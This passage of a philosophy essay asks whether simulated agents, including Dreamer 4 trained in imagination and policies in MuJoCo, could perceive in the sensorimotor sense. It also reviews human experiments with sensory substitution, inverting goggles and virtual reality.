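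Barkasi proposes instead that a dream contains only what shows up in consciousness at a given moment, while a perceptual experience also includes everything the perceiver could reach by exploring. He recalls a dream of picking up rubbish that included foam bowls with their right halves missing, as if cleanly cut off. One remembered dream is weak evidence, but the contrast doesn't depend on how vivid or steady dreams are.

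A persistent simulation, one that keeps its state between looks, is more like waking life than like a dream in each of these respects:

- **Blinking.** If the simulated camera has a shutter, closing it blanks the image while the scene stays as it was.
- **Stability.** The program stores the writing on a simulated card, so the renderer draws the same words when the agent looks back.
- **Checking.** The second look depends on the stored card and not on what the agent remembers, so the agent can find out that it was wrong.
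- **Completeness.** The hidden half of a bowl is there to be found, like the far side of the simulated bottle.

Programs sometimes leave parts of a world unfinished. The video game Minecraft, for example, doesn't create distant hills until a player approaches. But it uses fixed rules to compute them from a stored number, so the hills don't depend on what the player expects.

People often call dreams simulations or compare them to virtual reality. According to a commentary published by New Hampshire Public Radio (2016), dreams are not generally simulations, and researchers who describe them this way may be caught up in a metaphor. The comparison is misleading here because a dream lacks the stored scene that makes it useful to look again in a simulation.

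### A vat that turns into a body

A brain in a vat seems to be in the same position as a dreamer, except that a computer feeds it signals from outside. Thompson and Cosmelli work through the engineering and argue that the vat would have to do much more than philosophers usually imagine, so much that it would in effect be a body.

The brain would have to float in a protective fluid that removed its waste. It would also need something like blood, with a pump and a way of replenishing oxygen and glucose. The flow would have to adjust in the right part of the brain at the right time, because active neurons need more blood than resting ones. The dizziness people sometimes feel after standing up quickly shows how sensitive the brain is to its blood supply.

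The brain also generates much of its own activity, so an outside controller could not decide alone what it needs. The brain would have to help regulate the apparatus that regulated it. Thompson and Cosmelli think that only a self-sustaining, self-regulating system could do this, and such systems are organisms. They conclude that a working vat would be a substitute body, and that the brain and vat together would be "an embodied agent in the world".

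The substitute body needn't look like ours or be made of flesh, and in the usual brain-in-a-vat story a supercomputer provides the brain's sensory signals. If the result can still be an embodied agent in a world, then a simulated agent's computed surroundings don't rule out its embodiment. Thompson and Cosmelli don't say whether "the world" is the laboratory or the computed scene, but the brain explores the scene and knows nothing of the laboratory.

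Cosmelli and Thompson (2012) define a body as a self-regulating system that has its own internal processes and can interact with the outside world by sensing and moving. A simulated robot arm can sense and move, but it doesn't regulate itself, and the policy that controls it doesn't depend on it doing so. If the engine deleted the arm, the policy would still turn inputs into commands.

The computer comes closer to doing what the vat does. Its power supply keeps the policy running, and its fan may speed up when the processor works harder, somewhat as blood flow increases around active neurons. But the agent can't sense or move the fan. An animal explores with the same body that keeps its brain alive, while the simulated agent has nothing that does both.

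A programmer could simulate the controller in more detail, with neurons that fail unless a simulated heart supplies them with blood. The controller and body would then depend on each other within the simulation. But it is unclear whether this is the kind of dependence Thompson and Cosmelli have in mind, just as it is unclear whether a simulated cell needs sugar or only represents something that does. Their argument weakens the case for an ordinary trained policy more than it helps it, because it makes the physical origin of the agent's surroundings less important but requires a body that the agent doesn't have.

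### Training inside a world model

So far the agent's surroundings have come from a physics engine separate from the policy. Some agents, such as those in the Dreamer series, instead learn inside their own world model, a learned model that predicts what the agent will sense after a given action.

*Dr. Strategy* (2024) describes an agent with a similar design, and its equations show how acting differs from imagining. Let *z* be the world model's internal summary of the situation, *a* the agent's action and *o′* the sensory input that follows. The model has two ways of computing the next summary:

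- when the agent acts in its environment, *z′* = *repr*(*z*, *a*, *o′*);
- when it imagines, *z′* = *dyn*(*z*, *a*).

The second equation has no *o′*, so the model relies on its own prediction, and nothing from the environment can correct it. *Dr. Strategy* calls training on such predictions "dreaming". Its agent alternates between training and exploration, so the environment can regularly expose the model's errors.

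Dreamer 4 doesn't have these opportunities during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on recordings of people playing Minecraft, and it didn't interact with the game itself until training was over (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the recordings total 2,500 hours. Training has three phases.

In the first phase, the world model learns to predict the recordings. One part compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers. Another part receives these numbers mixed with random noise, along with the earlier frames and the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and learns to recover the clean numbers. It can then start from pure noise and produce a frame that never occurred. Each generated frame helps determine the next, so small errors could build up, and Hafner and colleagues designed the training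 to limit this.

In the second phase, engineers add a policy and a reward model to the same network. The policy learns to imitate the players' actions on a given task, and the reward model learns to predict how much reward each situation brings. Both can use everything the world model computes, but the world model can't use anything from them. Its predictions therefore respond to the agent's actions and not directly to its task, so being assigned to find a diamond doesn't by itself make one more likely to appear.

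In the third phase, the policy practises on imagined experience:

1. The program takes a short stretch of recorded play as a starting point.
2. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates what would follow, and the two continue in turn.
3. The reward model assigns a reward to each imagined step, and another added part estimates the total future reward. Later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.997, so one about 230 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one.
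4. The program compares how well the imagined sequence went with that estimate. It makes actions that led to better results than expected more likely, and makes the others less likely.

The main network stays fixed, so the policy can't earn reward by changing the world model. The program also penalises the policy for moving too far from its earlier imitation of the players.

Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The imagined world must therefore resemble the game closely enough to teach useful skills, but that resemblance doesn't place it outside the agent.

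During imagination, one network generates the surroundings and supplies the policy with its view of them. The policy uses the network's internal results directly, and Hafner and colleagues turned imagined sequences into images only so that people could see them. The program keeps no map of the imagined world apart from the sequence it has generated. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the model as predicting each frame from a limited number of earlier ones. If the agent turned away from a sign for long enough, the words on it would be lost unless later frames preserved some trace of them. When the agent turned back, the model would have to generate the sign again from noise. The new words could be different, as in LaBerge's dreams, and neither version would be the correct one.

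| Arrangement | Separate hardware | Separate state, reached through the senses | Independent of the agent's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dreaming person | No | No | Partly, since nightmares are unwelcome |
| An agent in a separate simulator | Depends on the set-up | Yes, if the policy doesn't receive the full state | Yes |
| Dreamer 4 training in imagination | No, one network does both | No | Partly, since predictions follow its actions and not its task |

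Dreamer 4 only partly meets the independence criterion because no separate fact can contradict its world model in imagination. If the model wrongly predicts that hitting a block in some odd way produces a diamond, then the imagined block produces one, and the policy may learn to rely on a mistake that could be discovered only in the game itself.

A simulated world can be outside an agent even if a learned model generates it, because the agent may have no access to the model's internal workings. If the model kept track of what it had generated, it could serve as an outside memory, as a physics engine does.

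Once Dreamer 4 starts playing Minecraft, the network receives frames from the game, which keeps its own record of where every block is. The policy may be the same as at the end of training, but it can now check the game. By Noë's standard, being able to do so matters more than how the policy learned. Noë has suggested that dreams might replicate perception because of the dreamer's earlier waking life, but Barkasi objects that on Noë's own account experience depends on interacting with the things one is experiencing now. If Barkasi is right, Dreamer 4's imagined play wouldn't become perception even after years of practice in a real simulator, and having learned in imagination wouldn't stop the network from perceiving the game.

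## How closely simulated laws match optics and mechanics

An agent that repeatedly presses or looks at an object learns the laws of its surroundings. A physics engine's laws resemble those of ordinary objects but differ in ways that engine developers describe in some detail. An agent in a simulation therefore masters slightly different laws from those a person masters in a kitchen. How much this matters depends on how large the differences are and which laws the sensorimotor theory treats as relevant.

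### Time steps and contact

MuJoCo's *XML Reference* gives a default time step of 0.002 seconds, or 500 steps for each simulated second. At each step the engine works out an object's acceleration *a*, and then, in its simplest method, updates the velocity *v* and the position *q*:

*v′* = *v* + *ha*, *q′* = *q* + *hv′*

Here *h* is the length of the step. A ball that falls from rest for one second should cover 4.905 metres. With the default step, these formulas give 4.915 metres, because each step uses the velocity from the end of that step. Few policies would need to allow for this one-centimetre error, and halving the step halves it.

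Simulated contact departs further from ordinary mechanics. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter on the engine's mathematics, explains that touching objects overlap a little while a force pushes them apart. Users can make an object very hard but not perfectly hard. The developers defend the overlap by arguing that all physical materials deform to some extent, and they regard soft and hard contact as different approximations to reality.

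For the simplest case, MuJoCo gives a formula for how far an object sinks in before it comes to rest:

*r* = *a*ᵤ(1 − *d*)*T*²

The depth of the overlap is *r*, and *a*ᵤ is the acceleration the object would have without the contact. The "impedance" *d*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the contact resists, and the time constant *T* sets how quickly the engine reduces the overlap. By default, *T* is 0.02 seconds, and *d* rises from 0.9 to 0.95 over the first millimetre of overlap. Without the table beneath it, a block would accelerate downward at 9.81 metres per second squared, so it sinks 0.4 millimetres into the table if *d* is 0.9 and 0.2 millimetres if *d* is 0.95.

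The formula doesn't include the block's weight, so a paperback and a refrigerator sink to the same depth. On an ideal spring (*F* = *kx*), the refrigerator would sink much further.

The formula also makes the depth to which a finger sinks into a soft object depend on the finger's mass. Suppose an engineer fixes such an object to the table and sets *d* to 0.9 and *T* to 0.1 seconds. If a simulated finger with a mass of 0.1 kilograms presses with 2 newtons, *a*ᵤ is 20 metres per second squared and the finger sinks in by 2 centimetres, as it did with the ideal sponge. A finger with twice the mass, pressing with the same force, sinks in by only 1 centimetre. A steady push of 2 newtons would compress real foam by the same amount whatever the finger's mass. In O'Regan and Noë's terms, a law that seems to belong to the object depends partly on the agent's own apparatus.

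An engineer who wants a better sponge can mount a plate on a sliding joint with a spring. The force of such a spring follows

*f*(*x*) = *ax* + *bx*² + *cx*³,

where *x* is how far the joint has moved and the user chooses *a*, *b* and *c*. Setting *a* to 100 and the others to zero gives the ideal spring, and a positive *c* makes the plate stiffen as real foam does. The finger would still overlap the plate slightly.

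If someone pushes a finger into slow-recovering foam, pulls it out quickly and pushes again, the second push meets the dent left by the first. MuJoCo's contact model leaves this out and treats every object as having already recovered its shape. The contact law therefore omits part of what distinguishes a memory-foam pillow from a rubber one, and the agent couldn't discover it by pressing more carefully.

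### Friction, air and joint readings

In the usual textbook model, a surface can resist a sideways push up to some fraction *μ* of the force pressing the two objects together, whatever the direction of the push. MuJoCo's default is a cheaper approximation, which limits the sideways forces *f*ₓ and *f*ᵧ along two axes by

|*f*ₓ| + |*f*ᵧ| ≤ *μN*,

where *N* is the force pressing the objects together. If *N* is 10 newtons and *μ* is 0.5, friction can resist 5 newtons along either axis but only about 3.5 newtons diagonally. A perfectly smooth table then has something like a grain. Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution*, part of the documentation for another current engine, describes the effect as slight and notes that adding more directions would reduce it at a higher computing cost. MuJoCo also offers a version without the grain, and MuJoCo recommends trying it.

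When two simulated objects touch, the default rule uses the larger of their friction coefficients, although friction should depend on both surfaces. A bar of soap with a coefficient of 0.1 therefore isn't slippery to a finger with a coefficient of 1. An engineer can correct this by giving the soap's coefficient priority. Otherwise, the agent can't learn from touch that soap is slippery.

Some departures from real mechanics affect the agent's own body. By default, the engine ignores collisions between a body part and the part it is attached to, so a simulated forearm can pass through the upper arm.

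| Setting | MuJoCo's default | What the agent meets |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 0.002 seconds | Small errors in fast or long movements |
| Contact time constant | 0.02 seconds | Resting objects overlap by a fraction of a millimetre |
| Friction | Four-sided approximation | Grip varies with direction |
| Slip correction | Off | Held objects can slowly creep |
| Density and viscosity of air | Zero | A feather falls as fast as a hammer |

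Newer engines have adopted some of these choices. Newton, an engine that NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research announced in 2025, can run MuJoCo's solver. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, the engine converts its settings for contact stiffness and damping into MuJoCo's, and uses MuJoCo's defaults if either is zero or negative. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* also follows MuJoCo's convention for contact parameters. Isaac Lab's *Solver Transitioning*, a guide to using Newton for robot learning, describes the same choice between the two kinds of friction. Agents in different simulators may therefore share laws that come from one group's engineering decisions.

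The agent can also know its own body unusually well. In the MuJoCo tasks of Gymnasium, a collection of standard reinforcement learning problems, the agent receives the positions and velocities of its joints directly from the engine's state. The randomness in these tasks comes from noise added to the starting position. A physical robot's joint sensors have limited precision, so the fiftieth of a millimetre by which a plate gives way might be lost in the noise. With exact readings, an agent could detect it as reliably as the sponge's 2 centimetres. Engineers can add noise to the readings, but an agent trained without it would have mastered a law that no physical hand could follow as closely.

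### Two cards that match under every lamp

O'Regan and Noë pointed out that the light reflected from an object changes lawfully as the object, the observer or the light source moves, even though seeing red doesn't seem to involve acting the way feeling softness does. David Philipona and O'Regan expressed O'Regan and Noë's idea mathematically in 2006.

They described light only as the eye's three types of colour receptor would register it. Let *u* be the three numbers the receptors would register for the light falling on a surface, and *v* the three numbers for the light the surface sends back. Then, to a good approximation,

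*v* = *Au*,

where *A* is a 3 by 3 matrix that belongs to the surface. The matrix summarises what would happen if one carried the surface from lamplight to daylight. Some matrices almost wipe out one or two of the independent ways in which light can vary. Philipona and O'Regan found that the surfaces with such matrices largely coincide with the reds, yellows, greens and blues that speakers of many languages find easiest to name. In his debate with Block, O'Regan calls this work "only a very first step" but surprisingly successful.

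A typical renderer stores red, green and blue values for each surface and each light, and multiplies them channel by channel. If the agent's receptors are these three channels, the matrix is diagonal. Philipona and O'Regan studied the human eye, so the comparison with renderers is not theirs.

One grey card halves all three numbers. A second grey card halves the second and third, but its first output is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.1*u*₂. A real surface can approximate this because the sensitivities of the eye's receptors overlap.

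| Light (*u*) | First card | Second card |
|---|---|---|
| White lamp (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Reddish lamp (1, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.15) | (0.45, 0.25, 0.15) |

The cards match under the white lamp and differ under the reddish one, just as a jacket and trousers can match in a shop but not outdoors. This can't happen in a three-channel renderer. If two surfaces multiply the first channel by *ρ* and *σ*, and they match under a light whose first channel is *u*₁, then *ρu*₁ = *σu*₁, so *ρ* = *σ* as long as *u*₁ isn't zero. The same is true of the other channels, so surfaces that match under one light containing all three channels match under every light, and checking them under a second light reveals nothing new.

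The special colours would differ too. A renderer's matrix removes a channel when the surface's value for that channel is zero. Pure red, green and blue each remove two channels. Yellow, cyan and magenta each remove one, so yellow is no more special than the other two. If Philipona and O'Regan are right about why people single out four colours, an agent attuned to the renderer's laws should single out a different set. A renderer that tracked many wavelengths instead of three channels would bring the agent's laws closer to ours.

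The simulated eye also differs from a human one. Human colour receptors are dense in the centre of the retina and sparse at the edges, so colour information changes drastically as the eye moves away from an object. A standard simulated camera has an even grid of pixels, so it records colour as finely at the edge as in the middle. Most cameras on physical robots do the same, so this difference from human vision is not specific to simulation.

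### Worlds that a network generates

People set the laws in a physics engine by writing equations and choosing constants. Learned generators of interactive environments store no values for stiffness or friction and instead learn from recordings, as Dreamer 4's world model does. Their laws therefore depend on both the recorded world and what the people in the recordings happened to do. If nobody in the recordings squeezed a sponge with full force, the network has to extrapolate how the sponge would respond, and the agent encounters that extrapolated response.

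An engine applies the same code at every step, so a sponge with a fixed stiffness can't gradually harden, but in a generated world it might. When Google DeepMind announced its generator Genie 3 in August 2025, it said that the generated environments stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory reaching back about one minute. This was the developer's own description, and it was about whether things look the same when the agent returns to them. Even if the sponge looks the same, pressing it equally hard could dent it to a different depth.

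An agent can become attuned to a regularity only if the regularity lasts long enough to be learned. It needn't be perfect, since people cope with worn brakes and sticky drawers. But if a simulated sponge's stiffness changed unpredictably from one press to the next, by O'Regan's account the agent would have no stable law of softness to master, even if every image of the sponge looked convincing.

### Whether different laws mean a different quality

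If sensorimotor laws constitute the quality of an experience, unusual laws should give it an unusual quality and are no reason to think it has none. O'Regan and Noë tied mastery to a system's habitual setting, so an agent that handles simulated soap well has mastered the sensorimotor laws of simulated soap. It is harder to say how much the quality would differ from that of experience under ordinary laws.

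In a commentary on the 2001 article, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio questioned its apparent implication that every difference in sensorimotor laws makes a difference to conscious visual experience. They called this view "sensorimotor chauvinism". Two people whose eyes move at slightly different speeds are subject to slightly different laws, but it would be surprising if nothing ever looked the same to both of them. On this view, a simulated agent would be even less likely to share our visual experience, since hardly any of its laws match ours exactly.

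O'Regan's later answers to Block suggest two replies. One is that similar laws give similar qualities. If you stare at a coloured rectangle for a minute or two and then look at white paper, you see an afterimage that seems to grow as you move the paper away. Block thinks this is roughly the opposite of how real things behave. O'Regan answers that the afterimage obeys some of the laws of coloured surfaces and breaks others, so it looks like a coloured surface with odd properties. By the same reasoning, simulated soap could feel like soap that oddly doesn't slip.

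The other reply is that a person has access not to the details of the laws but to the familiar category, such as red, that the brain registers them as belonging to. Two perceivers whose laws differ in many details could then both be conscious of seeing red. This makes the theory less chauvinistic about what perceivers notice, although O'Regan still holds that the details contribute to the quality of the experience.

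Block objects that the theory leaves open which laws count. He cites an experiment in which Mel Goodale and Kelly Murphy placed five rectangular blocks at angles from 5 to 70 degrees off participants' line of sight. Participants reached for the blocks, and the gap between thumb and forefinger showed how accurately vision guided the hand. Accuracy was about the same at every angle, although by a standard measure conscious discrimination at 70 degrees is only about a tenth as good as at 5. The laws that guide grasping therefore seem to play no part in how blurred the block looks. Block argues that one can't exclude them without appealing to conscious experience, which the laws were supposed to explain.

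O'Regan thinks that being able to grasp things at the edge of vision, or step over a kerb without looking down, is part of what seeing them is like. He counts all the laws the brain is tuned to, meaning those that "make a difference in the organism's behavior". Block mentions experiments in which people try to avoid giving an answer that a stimulus suggests. They avoid it more often than usual if they perceived the stimulus consciously, and less often if they perceived it unconsciously. O'Regan attributes such differences to cognitive access, so he doesn't need a separate set of laws for unconscious perception.

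O'Regan's criterion gives plausible results for some simulated agents. Within the same engine, the grain in the friction matters for a policy that has learned to push blocks across a table along the axes, but much less for one that only stacks blocks from above. But a trained policy typically computes numerical commands from numerical readings, so a difference of a hundredth of a millimetre in a reading will usually change the next command in some decimal place. If every such change counts as a difference in behaviour, almost every discrepancy matters, and Clark and Toribio's charge applies again. To avoid this, the criterion needs a rule for which differences are big enough, and O'Regan doesn't supply one.

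Block's other challenge is to name one sensorimotor law common to seeing red, imagining red and dreaming of red. He draws on a visualization exercise in which people imagine a capital D turned a quarter-turn anticlockwise and placed on top of a J, which forms an umbrella. Block reports that his image includes nothing about where the light comes from or what would happen if he moved his head. If people can imagine red in the same way, laws about lighting can't be what makes the experience one of red, and a renderer that gets those laws wrong might still give an agent everything that experience requires.

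O'Regan replies that the common element is the law the brain registers as applying, whether or not it does, and that a person must have learned the law beforehand. If so, an agent that learned colours from a renderer would imagine the renderer's red. Block objects that being "tuned" to a law is only a metaphor, and that the three cases really share a brain state. O'Regan then explains that the brain detects that the current relation between action and input resembles one it has met before and classified. This can happen even without movement at that moment, such as when the fingers are poised at the end of a squeeze. This detection is described specifically enough to look for in an agent's policy, but the account works better for softness than for red because O'Regan never names the law that imagined and seen red are supposed to share.

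### What sim-to-real transfer shows

Sim-to-real transfer is a practical test of whether simulated laws are close enough to physical ones. To improve a policy's chances, engineers often randomise its training. Before each practice run, a program draws values for such things as friction, mass, motor delay and lighting from chosen ranges. If *ξ* stands for one set of values and *R*(*π*, *ξ*) for the total reward that policy *π* earns under them, training aims to maximise the average

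E[*R*(*π*, *ξ*)]

over all the sets the program might draw. The engineers hope that the physical world will behave like one more draw.

A policy without memory has to produce behaviour that works tolerably across the whole range, whereas memory lets an agent work out which version of the world it is in. If the agent presses a sponge with 1 newton and sinks in by 2 centimetres instead of 1, the stiffness must be 50 newtons per metre rather than 100, and the agent can adjust its next press. Such an agent is attuned to a family of laws and to the signs that distinguish them. This seems closer to human skill, since people also adjust to an unfamiliar sponge within a squeeze or two.

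In 2019, OpenAI trained a policy in the MuJoCo simulator with randomised physics to control a physical robot hand that turned a Rubik's Cube. A conventional program chose the moves and the policy carried them out. OpenAI reported that the hand solved the cube 60 per cent of the time when the scramble took 15 rotations to undo, and 20 per cent of the time for the hardest scrambles, which took 26. Dropping the cube ended the attempt, so every solve required a long stretch of handling without a drop.

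Results like this show that the simulated and physical laws agree closely enough in the respects that matter for the task, but not that the policy has mastered every law the two worlds share. Suppose randomised training produces a policy that squeezes every bar of soap as hard as it can. It may work on physical soap because slipperiness makes no difference to what it does, and by O'Regan's criterion slipperiness would then contribute nothing to the quality of its experience. A policy that tightened its grip when the soap began to slide would be much better evidence of mastery.

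Failure on a physical robot is also hard to interpret. A policy may drop a physical cube because the motors respond a few hundredths of a second later than they did in training. In that case, one simulated law did not match the robot, though the policy may have been perfectly attuned to that law in the simulation.

Successful transfer bears on whether the simulated and physical loops would have similar qualities. If a policy enters the same internal state when the agent presses foam as when it presses simulated sponges, and that state guides the agent's grip in the same way, then O'Regan has reason to say that softness would be much the same for the agent in both. This assumes that the agent feels something in at least one of them, which successful transfer does not show, since a robot can carry a glass without dropping it whether or not it feels anything.

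## What people experience under artificial sensorimotor laws

Nobody doubts that people have experiences, and people can describe them. Since the 1890s, experimenters have exposed people to artificial sensorimotor laws and recorded the effects on their perception.

Some of the devices change only the apparatus-related laws, so the user explores physical objects with what is in effect a new sense organ. In virtual reality, a program also computes the objects, so the object-related laws are artificial too.

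### Seeing with the skin

The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita developed devices that turn a television camera's picture into vibrations on a blind person's skin. O'Regan and Noë describe one with 400 vibrators on the user's back. In the earliest trials the camera was fixed, and users generally could not identify the objects in front of it. They succeeded only when they could move the camera themselves. They then began to perceive the objects as out in the room instead of on their skin.

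O'Regan and Noë treat this as confirmation that seeing is the ability to change one's sensory input in lawful ways. But a moving camera also provides many views of an object instead of one, and users may have needed those views more than control of the camera. To separate the effect of the views from that of control, an experimenter would have to move the camera for some users exactly as others had moved it.

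Practised users could still feel the vibrations themselves, for example if they itched, and they coped easily when experimenters moved the vibrators from the back to the forehead. The 400 vibrators were in two blocks, one on each side of the spine, yet users perceived no gap in the middle of the scene. Bach-y-Rita also reported that once, when the camera's zoom suddenly enlarged the image, a well-trained user threw his head back and raised his arms in front of him, although the vibrations were on his back. This is only one anecdote, but he probably would not have reacted this way if he had been slowly working out what the vibrations meant.

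Bach-y-Rita put "see" in quotation marks when describing what such people do, partly because users who had learned to recognise things with the device were disappointed that pictures of people they loved left them unmoved. O'Regan and Noë answer that emotional attachments may stay tied to the sensations a person had when the attachments formed. The device provides no colour or binocular depth, and its resolution is extremely poor. But they point out that we say colour-blind and one-eyed people see, and they would say the same of the device's users.

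Block argued in 2003 that users of tactile sensory substitution devices perceive space through tactile sensation, so their experience is still one of touch. In 2012 the philosopher Ophelia Deroy and the psychologist Malika Auvray compared using sensory substitution devices to reading, a skill that builds on an existing sense without becoming a new one. If these critics are right, an artificial law can change where things seem to be without changing which sense the experience belongs to. That would support only part of O'Regan's claim that sensorimotor laws constitute the quality of experience.

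### One photocell

The French researcher Charles Lenay reduced the idea to a single light sensor, which he attached to the forefinger of people who were blind or blindfolded. Whenever the finger pointed straight at a light, they heard a beep or felt a vibration. They worked out the light's direction by moving the finger sideways, and its distance by moving the arm in an arc while keeping the finger pointed at the light.

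The law for distance is easy to state. Suppose that the sensor is on the forearm, that the light is straight ahead of the shoulder, and that the upper arm has a length of 1. Let *α* be the angle between the upper arm and the line of the shoulders, and *γ* the angle between the forearm and the same line. The sensor points at a light at distance *L* when

*L* = sin *α* + cos *α* tan *γ*.

O'Regan and Noë give an equivalent formula using the angle at the elbow. With the upper arm straight out to the side, the forearm must point inwards at about 63 degrees to aim at a light at distance 2, and at about 79 degrees for one at distance 5. When the upper arm points straight ahead, the forearm does too, at 90 degrees for both lights. As the upper arm swings forward, the forearm therefore turns through 27 degrees to stay on the near light but only 11 to stay on the far one.

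Users soon said they no longer noticed the beeps or vibrations and instead sensed objects in front of them. They could sense an object even when the device was silent. O'Regan and Noë conclude that the experience comes from the potential to obtain changes in sensation, and they note that the vibration's location on the body doesn't matter.

An engineer could remove the lamps from Lenay's set-up, track the user's arm, and have a program sound the beep whenever the angles satisfied the formula for a stored *L*. The user would receive the same signals for the same movements, just as the agent did with the foam sponge and the simulated sponge, and would presumably sense a lamp where there was none. Nothing in the experience could reveal the mistake until the user tried to touch the lamp.

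### Goggles and a sense of north

Inverting goggles change the laws of a sense that people already have. George Stratton described the effects in 1897, and Ivo Kohler and James Taylor, among others, later ran longer studies. The wearers could do almost nothing at first but could move around within days. After about two weeks, their visual world felt normal.

People have strange experiences while they are adapting. After 18 days in reversing goggles, Grill, one of Kohler's observers, stood on the pavement and correctly saw which side the cars were driving on, but their number plates still looked like mirror writing. Kohler also reported that a candle that looked upside down turned upright when someone lit it. Taylor's subject practised by walking round a chair and touching it with his body. On the eighth day he saw the chair on both sides of him at once, though it looked rather ghostly on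 the side where it really was.

O'Regan and Noë argue that these reports fit a theory in which seeing consists of many skills, such as reading and reaching, that adapt separately. They argue that the reports don't fit a theory in which the brain gradually turns an inner picture round, because the car and its number plate would then turn together.

Only a few people have worn inverting goggles for long, and a wearer who calls the world "normal" may mean that it looks upright or only that they have got used to it. In 1999 David Linden and colleagues studied four people who wore the goggles for six to ten days. The wearers quickly learned to act skilfully, but the world did not come to look upright again. This suggests that people can learn to act under a new sensorimotor law while the world still looks wrong to them.

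Saskia Nagel, Peter König and colleagues tried to add a sense instead of altering one. In 2005 they described a belt of vibrators worn around the waist. The vibrator nearest magnetic north was always on, so the vibration moved around the body as the wearer turned. Four people wore the belt for six weeks. Their performance showed that they could use the signal, but only two reported a change in the quality of their experience. The other two trained under the same law, so either they mastered it less well or mastery isn't enough to change experience. All four knew what the belt was for, which could have influenced their reports.

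### When a program controls the object

In a flight simulator study by the NASA researcher Richard Haines, a large jet stood on the runway directly ahead during two landings in poor visibility. Two of the eight experienced airline pilots did not see it either time and landed straight through it.

These pilots controlled their simulated aircraft well, so responding skilfully to a computed scene didn't make them aware of everything in it. O'Regan would say that they lacked cognitive access to the jet. We can learn little from the study about artificial laws as such, because people watching two superimposed films can also follow one and miss the other.

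Keisuke Suzuki, Anil Seth and colleagues tested the role of sensorimotor laws more directly in 2019. They showed one eye a rapidly changing pattern, which hides what the other eye is looking at, often for several seconds, and measured how long participants took to become aware of the hidden object. Participants wore a headset and turned unfamiliar virtual objects using three interlocking cogs. The program either moved the object in response to the participant in real time or replayed movements from another occasion, and it either kept the normal direction of turning or reversed it.

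Objects that responded live broke through sooner than replayed ones, but reversing the direction made no difference. In a second experiment, participants moved the objects more freely with a motion tracker and had to identify each object's category. Live objects again broke through sooner.

The first experiment suggests that an object doesn't need to respond in the familiar way to gain this advantage. It gives less support to a theory about mastery, because the participants had far more practice with normal turning than with reversed turning. A preprint from December 2024, *Investigating the role of sensorimotor spatial dependencies in shaping conscious access*, adds to this problem. Participants learned to control visible objects that turned in the same direction as the hand, in the opposite direction, at right angles to it, or in random directions. The researchers then timed how long stationary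 objects took to break through. They had predicted that objects that had followed a rule would break through sooner than random ones, since a random response leaves nothing to learn. Participants controlled the objects less well as the rules got harder, but breakthrough times didn't differ significantly, and people who had mastered a rule better showed no advantage.

The researchers suggest that the live link between hand and object, which even the random objects had, may have masked any effect of the particular rule. If so, awareness speeds up because the object responds at all. O'Regan and Noë's theory also requires the particular rule to matter, because the laws of softness and hardness both link pressing to giving way and differ only in how they link them.

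Skora, Seth and Scott (2021), in *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience*, trained people to press a key with the index finger for one symbol and the little finger for another. They then measured how quickly the symbols broke through into awareness while participants prepared to respond with one of the fingers. In the first experiment, with 49 people in the analysis, symbols that matched the prepared finger broke through only 45 milliseconds sooner, out of more than six seconds, and the statistics favoured no effect. The second experiment, with 55 people, varied the required finger from trial to trial, and the advantage grew to 293 milliseconds. However, symbols that participants had never seen before broke through fastest. Skora and colleagues acknowledge that participants learned which action follows a symbol, whereas a sensorimotor law specifies what input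 follows an action.

Skora and colleagues discuss a more general weakness of breakthrough time. It measures when people report seeing something, and they may see it dimly for a while before they are confident enough to respond. A matching symbol might also make people respond faster after they have already seen it. Even a perfect measure would only show when people became aware of an object, while O'Regan's claim about laws concerns what the experience is like.

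Peveri, Barban and colleagues (2025), in *Depth perception changes following adaptation to cue-dependent invariants*, came closer to measuring what things look like. They used software to create a surface whose texture indicated one slant while the difference between the two eyes' images indicated another, a conflict that no evenly patterned board could produce. One group turned the surface with a joystick that moved both cues together and kept the conflict between them constant. In two other groups, the joystick moved one cue while the other stayed still. Before and after this training, participants adjusted an ordinary surface until it seemed to match the orientation of one with conflicting cues.

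Only the group that had moved both cues together made significantly different matches afterwards, although nobody had told them whether their movements were right. So people can adapt to a steady artificial law, and this affects how they later judge surfaces they aren't moving. The groups were small, with about ten people each. No group simply watched both cues move together, so the experiment doesn't show that participants had to control the surface themselves.

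People in virtual reality can also perceive according to laws they learned outside it. *Waving goodbye to contrast* reports two experiments in which people in virtual reality moved a hand that the display did not show. Striped patches behind the hand looked fainter to them, although nothing covered the patches. Outside virtual reality, a hand hides what is behind it, and participants seem to have seen the patches partly according to that law. An agent that had always lived in a simulation where hands are transparent would not have learned it.

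### Blackmore's three tests

O'Regan and Noë thought a general framework like theirs couldn't be verified directly. Blackmore (2001) disagreed in *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision* and proposed experiments that would each replace natural sensorimotor laws with artificial ones.

In the first, people would wear goggles that scramble the image completely. Blackmore thought the theory predicts that they would start out effectively blind and gradually come to see normally, with no more difficulty than people whose goggles turn the image upside down. Her prediction about difficulty is doubtful, because inversion keeps neighbouring points next to each other, so wearers can still use much of what they have mastered. Scrambling would take that away, so someone who accepts the theory could expect scrambled vision to take much longer to learn.

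The second test comes from the "facial vision" of blind people, who often feel a slight touch on the face when they are near a large object. Experiments have traced facial vision to echoes, and people still had the feeling when Kohler anaesthetised their faces. O'Regan and Noë suggest that the echoes change with small head movements much as contact with a veil would. Blackmore proposed letting people steer a pair of virtual ears by hand, and argued that they should feel objects on their hands if the theory is right.

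Blackmore's third test would separate control from input, which the trials with the fixed camera failed to do. One person explores a scene with normal eye movements while a partner receives exactly the same changing images, whatever the partner's own eyes do. Blackmore said the theory strongly predicts that the partner will be blind. But O'Regan and Noë allow that a paralysed person can see, so it would not refute the theory if the partner saw something too, perhaps a scene that seemed to slide about oddly.

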